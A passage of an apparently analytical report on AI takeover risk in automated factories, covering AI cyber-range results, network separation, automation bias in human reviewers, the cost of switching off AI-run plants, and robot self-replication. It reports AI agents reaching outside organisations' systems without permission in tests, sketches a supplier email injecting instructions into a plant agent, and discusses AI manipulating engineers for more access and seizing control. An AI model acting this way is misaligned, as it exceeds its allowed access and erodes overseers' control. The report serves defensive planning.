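An autonomous laboratory is more exposed to an AI takeover than a factory, though it makes only tiny amounts. It is built to make different things from day to day, it already stocks many ingredients, and its staff may not recognise an unusual experiment.

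### What human attackers have done

Human attackers have stopped and damaged plants, but no well-documented attack has made a factory turn out a different product.

Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, is the clearest case of hidden damage. It infected Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and made centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, break down while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so someone probably carried the program in on a portable device.

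The makers of Stuxnet needed detailed knowledge of one plant, and they reportedly rehearsed on working centrifuges of the same type. An AI might learn a lot from a company's documents but would have no equipment to rehearse on. A stolen digital twin of the process might partly substitute for it.

In 2017, attackers used software now called Triton to reach the safety system meant to prevent explosions and toxic gas leaks at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They seem to have made a mistake that caused the safety controllers to detect a fault and shut down part of the plant. The shutdown led investigators to the software. It is still unclear whether the attackers meant to cause an explosion. According to the manufacturer, the controllers had a physical key switch that should have blocked changes, but staff had left it in the position that allowed them. An interlock can therefore be a target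 too if an attacker can reach its software over a network.

Western governments say that Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a destructive program, against Ukraine in June 2017. It spread to companies around the world, including the American drug maker Merck. NotPetya disabled ordinary business computers and had no instructions about medicines or factories, but it still stopped Merck's production.

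Merck estimated that it lost about $260 million in sales in 2017 because of the attack, not counting repairs. That was about 0.65% of its total sales for the year, which Merck's *2017 Form 10-K* (2018) gives as $40.1 billion. The company could absorb the loss, but the shutdown also affected the supply of Gardasil 9, a vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancers. Merck borrowed doses from a stockpile of childhood vaccines kept by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which it blamed on both the shutdown and higher demand. It said the borrowing reduced third-quarter sales by about $240 million. By the end of the year it had replaced some of the doses, which cut the effect on annual sales to $125 million.

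The vaccine stockpile helped because it was already outside the factory when the computers failed. NotPetya also shows that an attacker can halt a plant while knowing little about it, so an AI that wanted to stop vaccine production would not have to understand vaccines.

Spoiling goods can be simple if the attacker doesn't mind being noticed. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* mentions hackers who tampered with supermarket refrigeration in France, spoiling food and starting fires. Insulin and many vaccines also need to stay cold, so a similar attack could spoil them. However, a warm storeroom is much easier to detect than a tablet that contains too little of its drug.

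### AI attacks on simulated office networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. It uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first time a model finished The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulation of a small company's office network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 the following month.

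The next office network was much better protected. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a simulated company that does commercially sensitive research. AISI planted no route into its systems, yet both OpenAI models took control of the research section in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. A GPT-6.2 Astra run had a median cost of $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

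In a real company, the research section might hold recipes or weapon designs, so an attacker could interfere with the second production decision without access to the plant's machines. An altered file would still have to pass the plant's own checks before it affected a finished product.

The test also left out some things that protect real companies. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and although the network had automatic protection, no security staff were watching it. A configuration error let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. Peter Haigh, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could get into some British company networks by themselves.

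Safeguards on commercial models may not help for long. Developers also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. In July 2026 AISI found that the best of these trailed the leading models by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten months in 2025. Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models during 2027.

Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that AI agents reached the systems of outside organisations without permission during tests in 2026. These incidents are not evidence that an AI could control a factory.

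### AI attacks on simulated plants

Evidence about industrial control systems is thinner. AISI has one test range for them, Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

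Cooling Tower was a small network with no defenders, and the model started with access to it. A plant with a night shift would be a harder target, because an operator might hear a pump stop or see a tank overflow even if the control screen looked normal.

The American contractor Booz Allen built a mock factory from real equipment at its laboratory in Virginia, with working controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm. It then gave AI models eight attack goals, and they met all of them, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). The models took over an operator's display and moved the arm. One run went from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes, which would leave a human defender little time to react.

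The models had to wait for a person's approval before any physical action, so the test did not show an AI moving machinery entirely on its own. Some commands also failed. A controller at first rejected a command to stop, and a setting on one device blocked an attempt to start a motor remotely. The models often found another way, and they mostly relied on ordinary functions of the equipment and factory-default passwords.

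Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it benefits from alarming results. The models met eight goals in a laboratory, but we can't infer from that how often they would succeed at a working plant. Moving a robot arm is also much easier than making it fit a fuel line inside a drone.

Another security company, Frenos, tested whether models could plan attacks on water and power systems. The three best commercial models produced workable plans in about 90% of attempts, Yeni Şafak reports. But the models' plans sometimes left out essential steps or depended on access the models didn't have. Frenos did not test whether the models could carry out the plans without human direction.

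As far as anyone has established, people still carry out the attacks that do physical damage. In the six months to October 2026, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven American states and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed any of these attacks to AI. In January, attackers who used Claude against a Mexican water utility found a possible route to its controls, but there is no evidence that they got further.

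An advanced AI with its safeguards removed could therefore probably halt a poorly defended plant, especially if a person chose the target. It is much less clear whether it could spoil a medicine and get the batch past independent checks. None of these tests covered making a plant produce something else, which would require deliveries, retooling and human help.

### Keeping the plant apart from the office

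The most direct defence is to put the plant's machines on a separate network, so that someone who breaks into the office network cannot send them commands directly. But complete separation is inconvenient, because managers want to know what the plant is making and how much material it has left.

A one-way data link lets a plant send temperatures and batch counts to an office without letting the office send anything back. In a common design, an optical fibre has a light source at the plant end and only a detector at the office end, so the office has no hardware for transmitting. Even a very capable AI could not get around this by exploiting a software flaw, although it could look for another route. Maintenance laptops and portable drives can still carry malicious software past the link, as one probably did at Natanz.

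Physical interlocks protect the machinery even if an attacker gets into the control system. A spring-loaded relief valve, for example, opens when the pressure is high enough, and no network command can keep it shut. But it can't prevent the plant from making tablets with too little of the active drug.

Staff can also disconnect a compromised plant and run it by hand, if the equipment has manual controls and someone has practised using them. This is more realistic for a batch blender that workers load with powder than for a continuous line, where controllers correct the flow every few seconds. A plant that cannot run by hand may have to stay shut until its engineers have checked and restored the software.

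CISA published the main official guidance on adding AI to such plants in December 2025, with other American agencies and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The American Hospital Association (2025) summarises the guidance's four principles. Plant owners should understand the particular risks of AI around machinery, and assess whether they have a good business reason to use it and how to protect the data it needs. They should also set rules for governing and testing the AI, and build safety and security into the systems that use it.

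For a tablet plant, the second principle might mean asking whether a language model needs a live connection to the press or whether a daily file of readings would be enough. CISA also warns that models of a process can drift over time and that AI could bypass safety procedures. Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT* adds that badly governed AI can create new ways for a plant to fail and for attackers to get in. The guidance is advisory, so its effect depends on whether plant owners follow it.

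After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, prepare to isolate damaged systems while keeping critical services running, and take offline old systems they can't patch or monitor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A medicine factory would find it difficult to fix vulnerabilities within hours, because its engineers have to assess a software change before they use it, and installing it may mean stopping the line. Old controllers also often run for decades. A plant that can't patch quickly therefore needs network separation more than an office does.

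### How convenience weakens the separation

Suppose a tablet plant sends its data to the office through a one-way link. An AI agent in the office reads the data and recommends changes to the schedule, and a planner types them into the plant's system. If the agent recommends 60 changes a day and each takes two minutes to enter, the planner spends two hours a day copying from one screen to another.

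The company lets the agent enter the changes itself. This saves the two hours, but the plant now needs a connection that accepts commands from the office. A few months later, engineers who want help with a faulty press give the same agent access to the controllers. The agent also reads emails from suppliers, because a late delivery affects the schedule.

Each of these connections is useful, but together they could let a stranger's email affect a machine. Language models sometimes follow instructions hidden in text they are only meant to read. A false message about a delivery could lead the agent to change the schedule, or even a setting on the press, without the sender breaking into anything. A misaligned agent would already have most of the access it needed.

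Shared connections make a break-in more damaging. In Booz Allen's mock factory, one gateway had open connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified, so someone who got into the gateway could reach all 14 at once. Engineers build gateways this way because logging in to each device separately takes time.

Faster ways of connecting equipment, such as Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, could add to the problem. When connecting a device took weeks, an engineer had time to ask whether the agent needed to control it or only read its measurements.

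The tablet company could save the planner's time and keep most of the separation. A small, fixed program between the agent and the plant could accept only a batch number, a quantity and a recipe the plant is already approved to use, and reject everything else, including any command to a machine. A person would still need to watch the totals. The agent could no longer help the engineers with their faulty press, and one of them would probably ask for an exception eventually.

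## Whether people who approve and can stop the machines really control them

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on a person. A quality manager approves a batch, an engineer accepts a change to a drone's design, or an operator stops a production line that has gone wrong. The law usually gives these people the authority they need. But they also have to notice mistakes in time, and the people who use the plant's products have to be able to do without them while it is stopped.

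### The jobs that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people find automated plants hard to supervise. Engineers often automate a process because they think operators are slow and unreliable. They then leave operators the tasks they could not automate, mostly watching the machines and taking over when something goes wrong. Automation also removes the easier work that gave operators practice for these harder tasks.

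An experienced operator can raise the temperature of a process smoothly with a few small adjustments. A beginner overshoots and then overcorrects, so the temperature swings around the target. Bainbridge points out that an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may have become a beginner again. The expert also has to take over just when the process is behaving strangely, which takes more skill than usual.

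An operator who takes over from a machine also needs to know what has just happened. In manually run plants, operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm on an automated line has no time to do this.

Watching the machines is also hard. According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms can monitor the readings instead, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a powder feeder slowly clogs, the controller turns the screw faster, and the flow looks normal until the screw can go no faster.

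Bainbridge calls it impossible for an operator to supervise a computer that a company installed because it makes better decisions than people. The operator has no good basis for choosing which of its decisions to reject.

Her paper draws on earlier studies of control rooms and cockpits, and she did not test her argument in a factory, but the argument seems to fit newer AI well. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. A quality reviewer who learned the job by investigating contaminated batches can probably spot a weak report from a language model. It is less clear who will be able to do so once the model has drafted every report for ten years.

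### Doctors, inspectors and cadets given wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. Researchers usually measure it by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it.

Some of the worst results come from an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that seemed to come from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

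Training in AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to look at ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Since half of the cases had no planted error, the gap on the flawed cases was probably about twice as large.

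Factory workers overruled most of an AI's wrong predictions in a study by Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. The 48 workers, at a Siemens plant in Switzerland, each judged 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects, with the help of an AI that scored each board from 0 to 100. Workers who saw only the score overruled 86.4% of the AI's wrong predictions, while those who also saw a heatmap of where the AI detected possible faults overruled 96.9%. Both groups took about five seconds per picture.

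Human approval made the inspection worse when workers saw only the AI's score. They caught 82% of the defective boards, while the AI alone would have caught 92.9%. Workers who saw the heatmap caught 93%.

The rates would probably be lower over a whole shift. At five seconds each, 200 pictures take about 17 minutes, well within Bainbridge's half hour. The AI's accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five or so of the 200 boards, so each worker had few chances to overrule it. Senoner and colleagues also left out two workers who had approved every board, though a factory owner would want to know about them.

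Heatmaps did not help radiologists reject bad advice. In a parallel test with 113 American radiologists, those who saw heatmaps overruled 50.8% of the AI's wrong predictions about chest X-rays, compared with 57.7% for those who did not. A worker can compare a circuit board with a picture of a good one, but a radiologist has no such reference for a patient's lungs.

The most encouraging result for weapons comes from Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to classify pictures of aircraft as friendly or enemy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants answered, saw advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9%. The rates were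 about 8% and 18% when counting only the rounds where the AI was wrong and adjusting for differences between the groups.

Military training may explain the gap, but Kahn and colleagues cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of their practice answers right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. Everyone had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which probably protected their judgement. In most plants, the AI's recommendation would already be on the screen. For its most important decisions, a plant could ask reviewers to record their own answer before seeing the AI's, although this would take more of their time.

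*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and no evidence in four others. All four tested experts on tasks that suited their expertise, while several of the nine paid online workers to judge matters they knew little about and had no stake in. So the bias seems weaker in people who know the job and have a reason to care. The two trials with doctors show that the bias can still be large among experts, although nobody's health depended on their answers.

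Reviewers may become less careful as an AI improves, because a long run of good recommendations gives them little reason to read the next one closely. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more of these errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

The effort of disagreeing also affects whether people overrule a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. In a medicine plant, accepting a recommendation might take one click, while rejecting it requires a written justification. Asking for a short reason either way would reduce that difference.

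Reviewers also struggle to notice what a recommendation leaves out. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested pilots who had to choose an airport. Six of the eight who received an AI recommendation chose the recommended airport without considering the traffic there, compared with one of the eight who had no AI. The groups are tiny, but the pilots' mistake resembles that of Purolea's owner, who never noticed that her AI-written procedures lacked validation.

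### Six thousand recommendations in a shift

Suppose a plant's AI makes 600 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, such as small changes to the schedule or machine settings. A reviewer who takes no breaks has 48 seconds for each. If 1% of the recommendations are wrong and the reviewer catches 70% of those, about two of the six errors get through.

The company then connects the AI to more machines, and the AI makes 6,000 recommendations a shift. The reviewer now has 4.8 seconds for each, about as long as the Siemens workers took. That can be enough to see that a component is missing from a circuit board, but not to work out whether starting one batch later will leave another without ingredients. If the reviewer still catches 70% of the errors, 18 get through, rising to 42 if the rate drops to 30%.

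The company could hire nine more reviewers, but that would use up much of what it hoped to save. It has cheaper options:

| Arrangement for 6,000 recommendations, 60 of them wrong | Errors that take effect |
|---|---|
| A reviewer checks everything and catches 70% of errors | 18 |
| A reviewer checks everything and catches 30% of errors | 42 |
| A reviewer checks a random 600 carefully, and the rest go ahead | About 56 |
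| Automatic limits block 40 errors, and a reviewer catches 70% of the other 20 | 6 |
| Automatic limits block 40 errors, and an independent test catches 90% of the other 20 | 2 |

Sampling does badly in this table because it stops very few errors directly, but it lets managers measure how well the AI works. With 48 seconds per item again, the reviewer finds about four errors a shift, or about eight if the AI's error rate doubles. One bad shift could be chance, but over ten shifts the reviewer would find about 84 errors instead of 42, and managers would have good reason to suspend the AI. Sampling is much weaker against a rare disaster. A single dangerous recommendation among the 6,000 has a 10% chance of being in the sample, and a reviewer who catches 70% of errors would find it only 7% of the time.

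An automatic limit rejects any setting outside a range that engineers have approved. It works as well on the six-thousandth recommendation as on the first, but it does not block a bad setting within that range.

An independent test checks the product or the plan by a separate method. A laboratory can dissolve a tablet and measure the drug without trusting the AI's account of how the plant made it. The 90% in the example applies only if the test can catch errors that the limits miss and does not share a sensor with the AI.

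Other AI models can provide a weaker independent check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed cases with advice from ChatGPT, some of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light based on how three models from different families rated each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and the trial doesn't show which of the two aids helped. Models that learned from similar text may also miss the same errors.

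In the last row of the table, nobody reviews individual recommendations, yet fewer errors get through than with a hurried reviewer. The figures are invented, and a real plant would have to measure its own, but they suggest that companies should spend their reviewers' time on samples, unusual cases and the limits themselves.

### Checking the checkers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to enable the people who oversee it to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that this is the only psychological bias the act names. Awareness alone seems a weak remedy, since the doctors who had taken a 20-hour course still showed the bias.

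A company could measure the bias instead. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes secretly adding mistakes to an AI's output to see whether people catch them. The tablet plant might insert five false recommendations in each shift and have software cancel any that the reviewer approves. If the reviewer caught 35 of the 50 inserted over ten shifts, their true catch rate would probably be between about 57% and 83%. That range is too wide to compare two good reviewers, but the test would still identify one who approves everything.

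Bainbridge warns against artificially increasing the number of computer failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the computer. She also mentions a study in which computer help made performance worse, because operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer too. Staff may be less likely to lose trust if they know that some mistakes are planted, and roughly how many. The drills are still a proposal, and a successful trial in a working plant would strengthen the argument for them.

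### An off switch that nobody can afford to use

Stopping a machine is often simpler than judging its recommendations. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that an off switch works well if people can spot the danger in time, trace it to equipment they can reach, and stop that equipment without creating a greater hazard. The third condition is the hardest to meet at a plant whose products people depend on.

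Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to switch off an AI and still find it difficult to do so because it has no workable alternative. They therefore ask whether people could reverse the delegation in practice, rather than whether they have a right to. The writers who fear gradual delegation expect people to lose control in this way.

Suppose a single AI-run plant makes a drug for 10,000 patients. A regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI has let through a fault that would seriously harm one patient in ten this month. If the plant keeps running, the expected number of patients seriously harmed is 100 (10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if 2% of patients would suffer serious harm from a month without the drug, stopping the plant would harm 200. The regulator therefore has a good reason not to stop the plant, even though it has full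 legal power to do so. Stopping would do less harm only if the chance of a fault were above 20%.

If five makers each have a plant that supplies a fifth of the patients, and each plant can raise its output by a quarter, the other four can replace everything a suspect plant made. Stopping that plant would then do patients very little harm, so the regulator could act on a 1% suspicion and apologise later if it was wrong.

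Even when five companies sell the same drug, its supply can be fragile. If all five buy the active ingredient from one factory, a fault there affects them all. If they all use the same AI to judge their batches and that AI is faulty, the regulator may have to stop all five at once. And if none has spare capacity, closing one plant leaves a fifth of the patients without the drug.

In peacetime, weapons plants are easier to stop than medicine plants. An army that isn't fighting uses few missiles, so a month's delay may do little harm, but people with diabetes need insulin every day. This difference can disappear quickly in a war, as in the earlier example of the two rival drone makers.

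Even after the plant stops, staff still have to trace and recall suspect vials that have already left it, which requires records that the AI has not corrupted. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a process may run on several systems in different organisations, so switching off one copy may not be enough. A stop plan has to specify who can order the stop, which systems it covers and how essential work will continue.

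### What it costs to keep a way back

Sienicki and Sienicki suggest making interruptions less costly through independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested transitions. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how well any of these work. Costs vary greatly from plant to plant, so the ones below are illustrations.

Bainbridge suggests that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. If operators ran a line by hand for half an hour in every eight and made 20% less during that time, the plant would lose 1.25% of its output. Some operators may welcome the practice. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched it to manual. Operators at a medicine plant could practise on powder that contains no drug, so that a beginner's mistakes would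 not reach patients. Simulators can teach the staff of a continuous tablet line to diagnose faults, but the plant would still need a simpler batch process as a fallback, with equipment and procedures that regulators had already approved.

Keeping four engineers at $150,000 each would add $600,000 a year to a plant's costs, or 0.6 cents per tablet if it makes 100 million a year. That is little for a patented drug but significant for a maker of cheap generics. Bainbridge argues that people gain this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, so the engineers would also have to do some of the work themselves. Her argument is based on how skill and memory work, not on a comparison of plants that kept their experts with plants that didn't.

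A second supplier gives a buyer an alternative. If a hospital group bought 20% of a drug from a second company that charged 30% more, its total bill for the drug would rise by 6%. The cisplatin shortage of 2023 shows how much harm can follow when one factory supplies half of a market, but not how many suppliers would have been enough or whether the others would have had the ingredients to expand. The second company should also use different production software, which buyers rarely ask about.

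A stockpile lets a regulator stop a plant before anyone is sure something is wrong. In the example with one maker, two months of stock would let the regulator close the plant at once and investigate while patients kept taking the drug. For a medicine that costs the health service $12 million a year, this would tie up $2 million, plus the cost of storage and of any doses that expire. Merck's use of a vaccine stockpile after NotPetya is evidence that the method works, at least for a product that keeps well and a shutdown that ends. If a faulty AI helped make the stockpile, the stock might have the same fault, so part of it should date from before any major change to the software.

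Under two-person release, two people must separately approve a batch or shipment. If each catches 70% of errors independently, 9% get past both, compared with 30% for one person. But if they read the same AI summary, or the second trusts the first, they will tend to miss the same errors. If the second person missed 80% of whatever the first had missed, 24% of errors would still get through. The rule also doubles the number of reviews, so a company that adds no staff halves the time for each one. The experiments with doctors and inspectors tested people who worked alone, so they don't show how much a second reviewer would help. Requiring two approvals probably helps more against one dishonest manager or one stolen password than against a mistake that both people are likely to make.

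Limits on what an agent may do are the cheapest of these measures to introduce. In a report on preparing for loss of control, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguish an AI's "affordances" from its permissions. Affordances are the opportunities its surroundings give it to affect the world, such as a connection to the recipe database. Permissions are what it is authorised to do with them, such as reading recipes but not editing them. Staff at the tablet plant would first decide whether the scheduling agent needs the connection. If it does, engineers would list every action the connection makes possible, including harmful ones, and then grant only the permissions the agent needs for its task, which is known as the principle of least privilege.

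Stix and colleagues also warn that a future AI might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more access. An agent might tell a tired engineer, perhaps truthfully, that it could clear a backlog if it were allowed to edit recipes. A company could require approval from someone who doesn't benefit from the faster work, and make extra permissions expire when the job is done. The drawbacks are mostly delay and inconvenience, which are also why such limits tend to loosen.

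Stix and colleagues argue that economic and strategic pressure will probably lead society to give advanced AI enough access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so limits on that access would still be needed even if alignment were solved. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not estimate how likely any particular disaster is. They also recommend emergency plans that are easy to put into effect.

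A plant can test its plan for running without the AI by switching the AI off. Every three months, managers could suspend the scheduling agent for a day without warning the planners, and see whether the planners can still decide what to make and get the right ingredients to each line. The plant might lose some production that day. If the planners need three days to produce a usable schedule, the plant needs at least three days of stock before managers can safely switch the agent off.

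## Whether production could run and grow without people

The takeover argument depends on a whole network of industries being able to run without human labour, not just one plant. Some factories already run for long periods with nobody on the floor, and a few researchers have estimated how fast such factories could multiply if robots could do every job in them.

### What FANUC's factories do unattended

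FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots and machine-tool controllers, has the best-known lights-out factories. In 2001 it disclosed that it was using robots to build robots. Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023) repeats an estimate that a FANUC factory builds 50 robots a day and can run unattended for up to 30 days.

The 30 days may not apply to the whole factory. A company history in FANUC's *Integrated Report 2025* (2025) says that in 2002 "robot cells" made possible 720 hours of continuous unmanned operation, which is exactly 30 days. A robot cell is a group of machine tools with robots that load and unload them. It shapes metal parts, which is a much narrower job than building a complete robot.

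FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes 13 of these cells, each with four to six machine tools and as many robots. Some robots use magnets or suction to pick rough parts out of a jumbled pile. Others find each part with a camera and place it in a machine tool. If the camera misses a part, the system tries again, because even a minor stoppage could leave a cell idle until someone arrives. Inspecting screws and checking parts by eye are still hard to automate. FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* describes another plant, where machines handle everything from material supply to shipping, including changing the jaws that grip the metal.

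People do more of the assembly. Workers and robots together assemble the heavy parts of FANUC's moulding and wire-cutting machines, according to the company's *Introduction of Factories*, though robots carry out every step in making servo amplifiers, the electronics that drive the motors. FANUC uses more than 4,000 robots in its own factories, an executive says in Controls, Drives & Automation's *Leading by example*. People still maintain, program and supervise them, according to Industrial Automation India.

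Fabco-Air, a Florida company that makes pneumatic valves and actuators, has run machines unattended for about two decades. Its day shift sets up the lathes and checks that they work, then leaves them to run overnight or all weekend. A robot collects the finished parts and shows them to a camera, which can reveal a broken tool. Machine Design reports that operators remain on call at home, where they follow the machines on their phones and decide whether a fault is worth a trip to the plant. They would probably stay home if the machine had only two hours of work left.

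### Five million robots and several thousand humanoids

The world had five million working industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. The federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029. If growth continued at 9% a year, the total would double about every eight years.

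Humanoid robots could matter more to the takeover argument, because they might do jobs designed for people without anyone rebuilding the factory. About 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold for commercial and professional use in 2025. Most current uses are specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely, the International Federation of Robotics says in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Many of the buyers were research institutions, or companies that wanted data for training AI. Carmakers were testing only a handful or a few dozen in their plants, the federation's secretary general said in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*.

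The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*. IDC and the federation may not count the same machines.

Makers publish few figures on failures. At a Chinese bearing factory owned by ZhaoFeng, 15 humanoids from Leju Robotics load and unload parts. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports a success rate above 98%. Each robot takes 35 to 40 seconds per cycle, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. If all 15 robots worked continuously and failed 2% of the time, one would fail about every two minutes. Most failures might only need a second attempt, but a person would have to deal with the rest.

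After a year, the robots had handled more than 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours. At their usual speed, one robot would take 600 to 700 hours to handle that many parts, so the 1,000 hours are probably the total for all 15. If so, each robot worked an average of less than 70 hours that year.

In a longer trial at BMW's plant in South Carolina, a humanoid called Figure 02 moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Those totals don't show how often staff had to help. The robot's maker, Figure, also claims that several of its robots sorted parcels for about 200 hours without an operator stepping in, according to Kommersant's *IFR*. The same article reports that the battery maker CATL has a robot that fits connectors with more than 99% accuracy. Less familiar work is harder. In 30 homes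 where they had never trained, Figure's robots finished 56% of their attempts at chores such as making beds.

### From a robot arm back to the mine

If FANUC's factory could make 50 robots a day for 30 days with nobody in it, it would make 1,500 robots. A typical robot arm has six joints, each with a motor and a set of precision gears, so the factory would need 9,000 motors and 9,000 sets of gears.

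FANUC makes an unusually large share of its own parts. FANUC says it casts, presses, moulds, machines and paints many of them, and takes some products from machining to final testing at its Mibu site. But other companies supply the metal, which comes from smelters and mines. The motors in robot arms usually contain rare-earth magnets, and China refines most of the world's rare earths. The controller needs chips, and chip factories need very pure gases and chemicals from specialist suppliers, as well as engineers to service their machines on site.

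All these plants need electricity, and Japan imports most of the fuel for its power stations. Cutting tools also wear out, and machining uses up cutting fluid. FANUC protects itself by buying from several suppliers and keeping spare parts in stock. Customers' robots break down too, so FANUC has more than 280 service locations around the world.

Automating final assembly might remove little of the human work needed to make a product. Suppose a robot takes 200 hours of human work across its whole supply chain, including 10 hours in final assembly. Automating that assembly removes 5% of the work and leaves 190 hours in mines, chip factories, power stations, trucks and repair shops. An unstaffed insulin line would likewise need sterile vials and filters from other plants. Anduril's Arsenal-1 has not yet automated even its final line.

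### The three stages of an industrial explosion

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *The Industrial Explosion* in 2025. In it, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe a feedback loop that could follow if robots could do all this work, in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They call the piece a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They also think a faster industrial explosion would let a misaligned AI overthrow humanity sooner.

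In the first stage, AI directs human workers. A worker might wear a camera and microphone and receive advice on each task while an AI coordinates the whole site. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better individual work could double output, better organisation could triple it, and people moving from office jobs to manual work could double it again. Together, these gains would multiply output by 12, which they round to about 10.

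This estimate seems high. The threefold gain comes from comparing the best firms with the average, but the best firms may already have better workers and machines, so the estimate could count some gains twice. Making ten times as many drones would also take roughly ten times as much material, which better instructions alone can't supply.

In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the workers. No single robot would have to copy itself. A network of factories would make parts for machines that make other machines, until together they could reproduce the whole network. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways:

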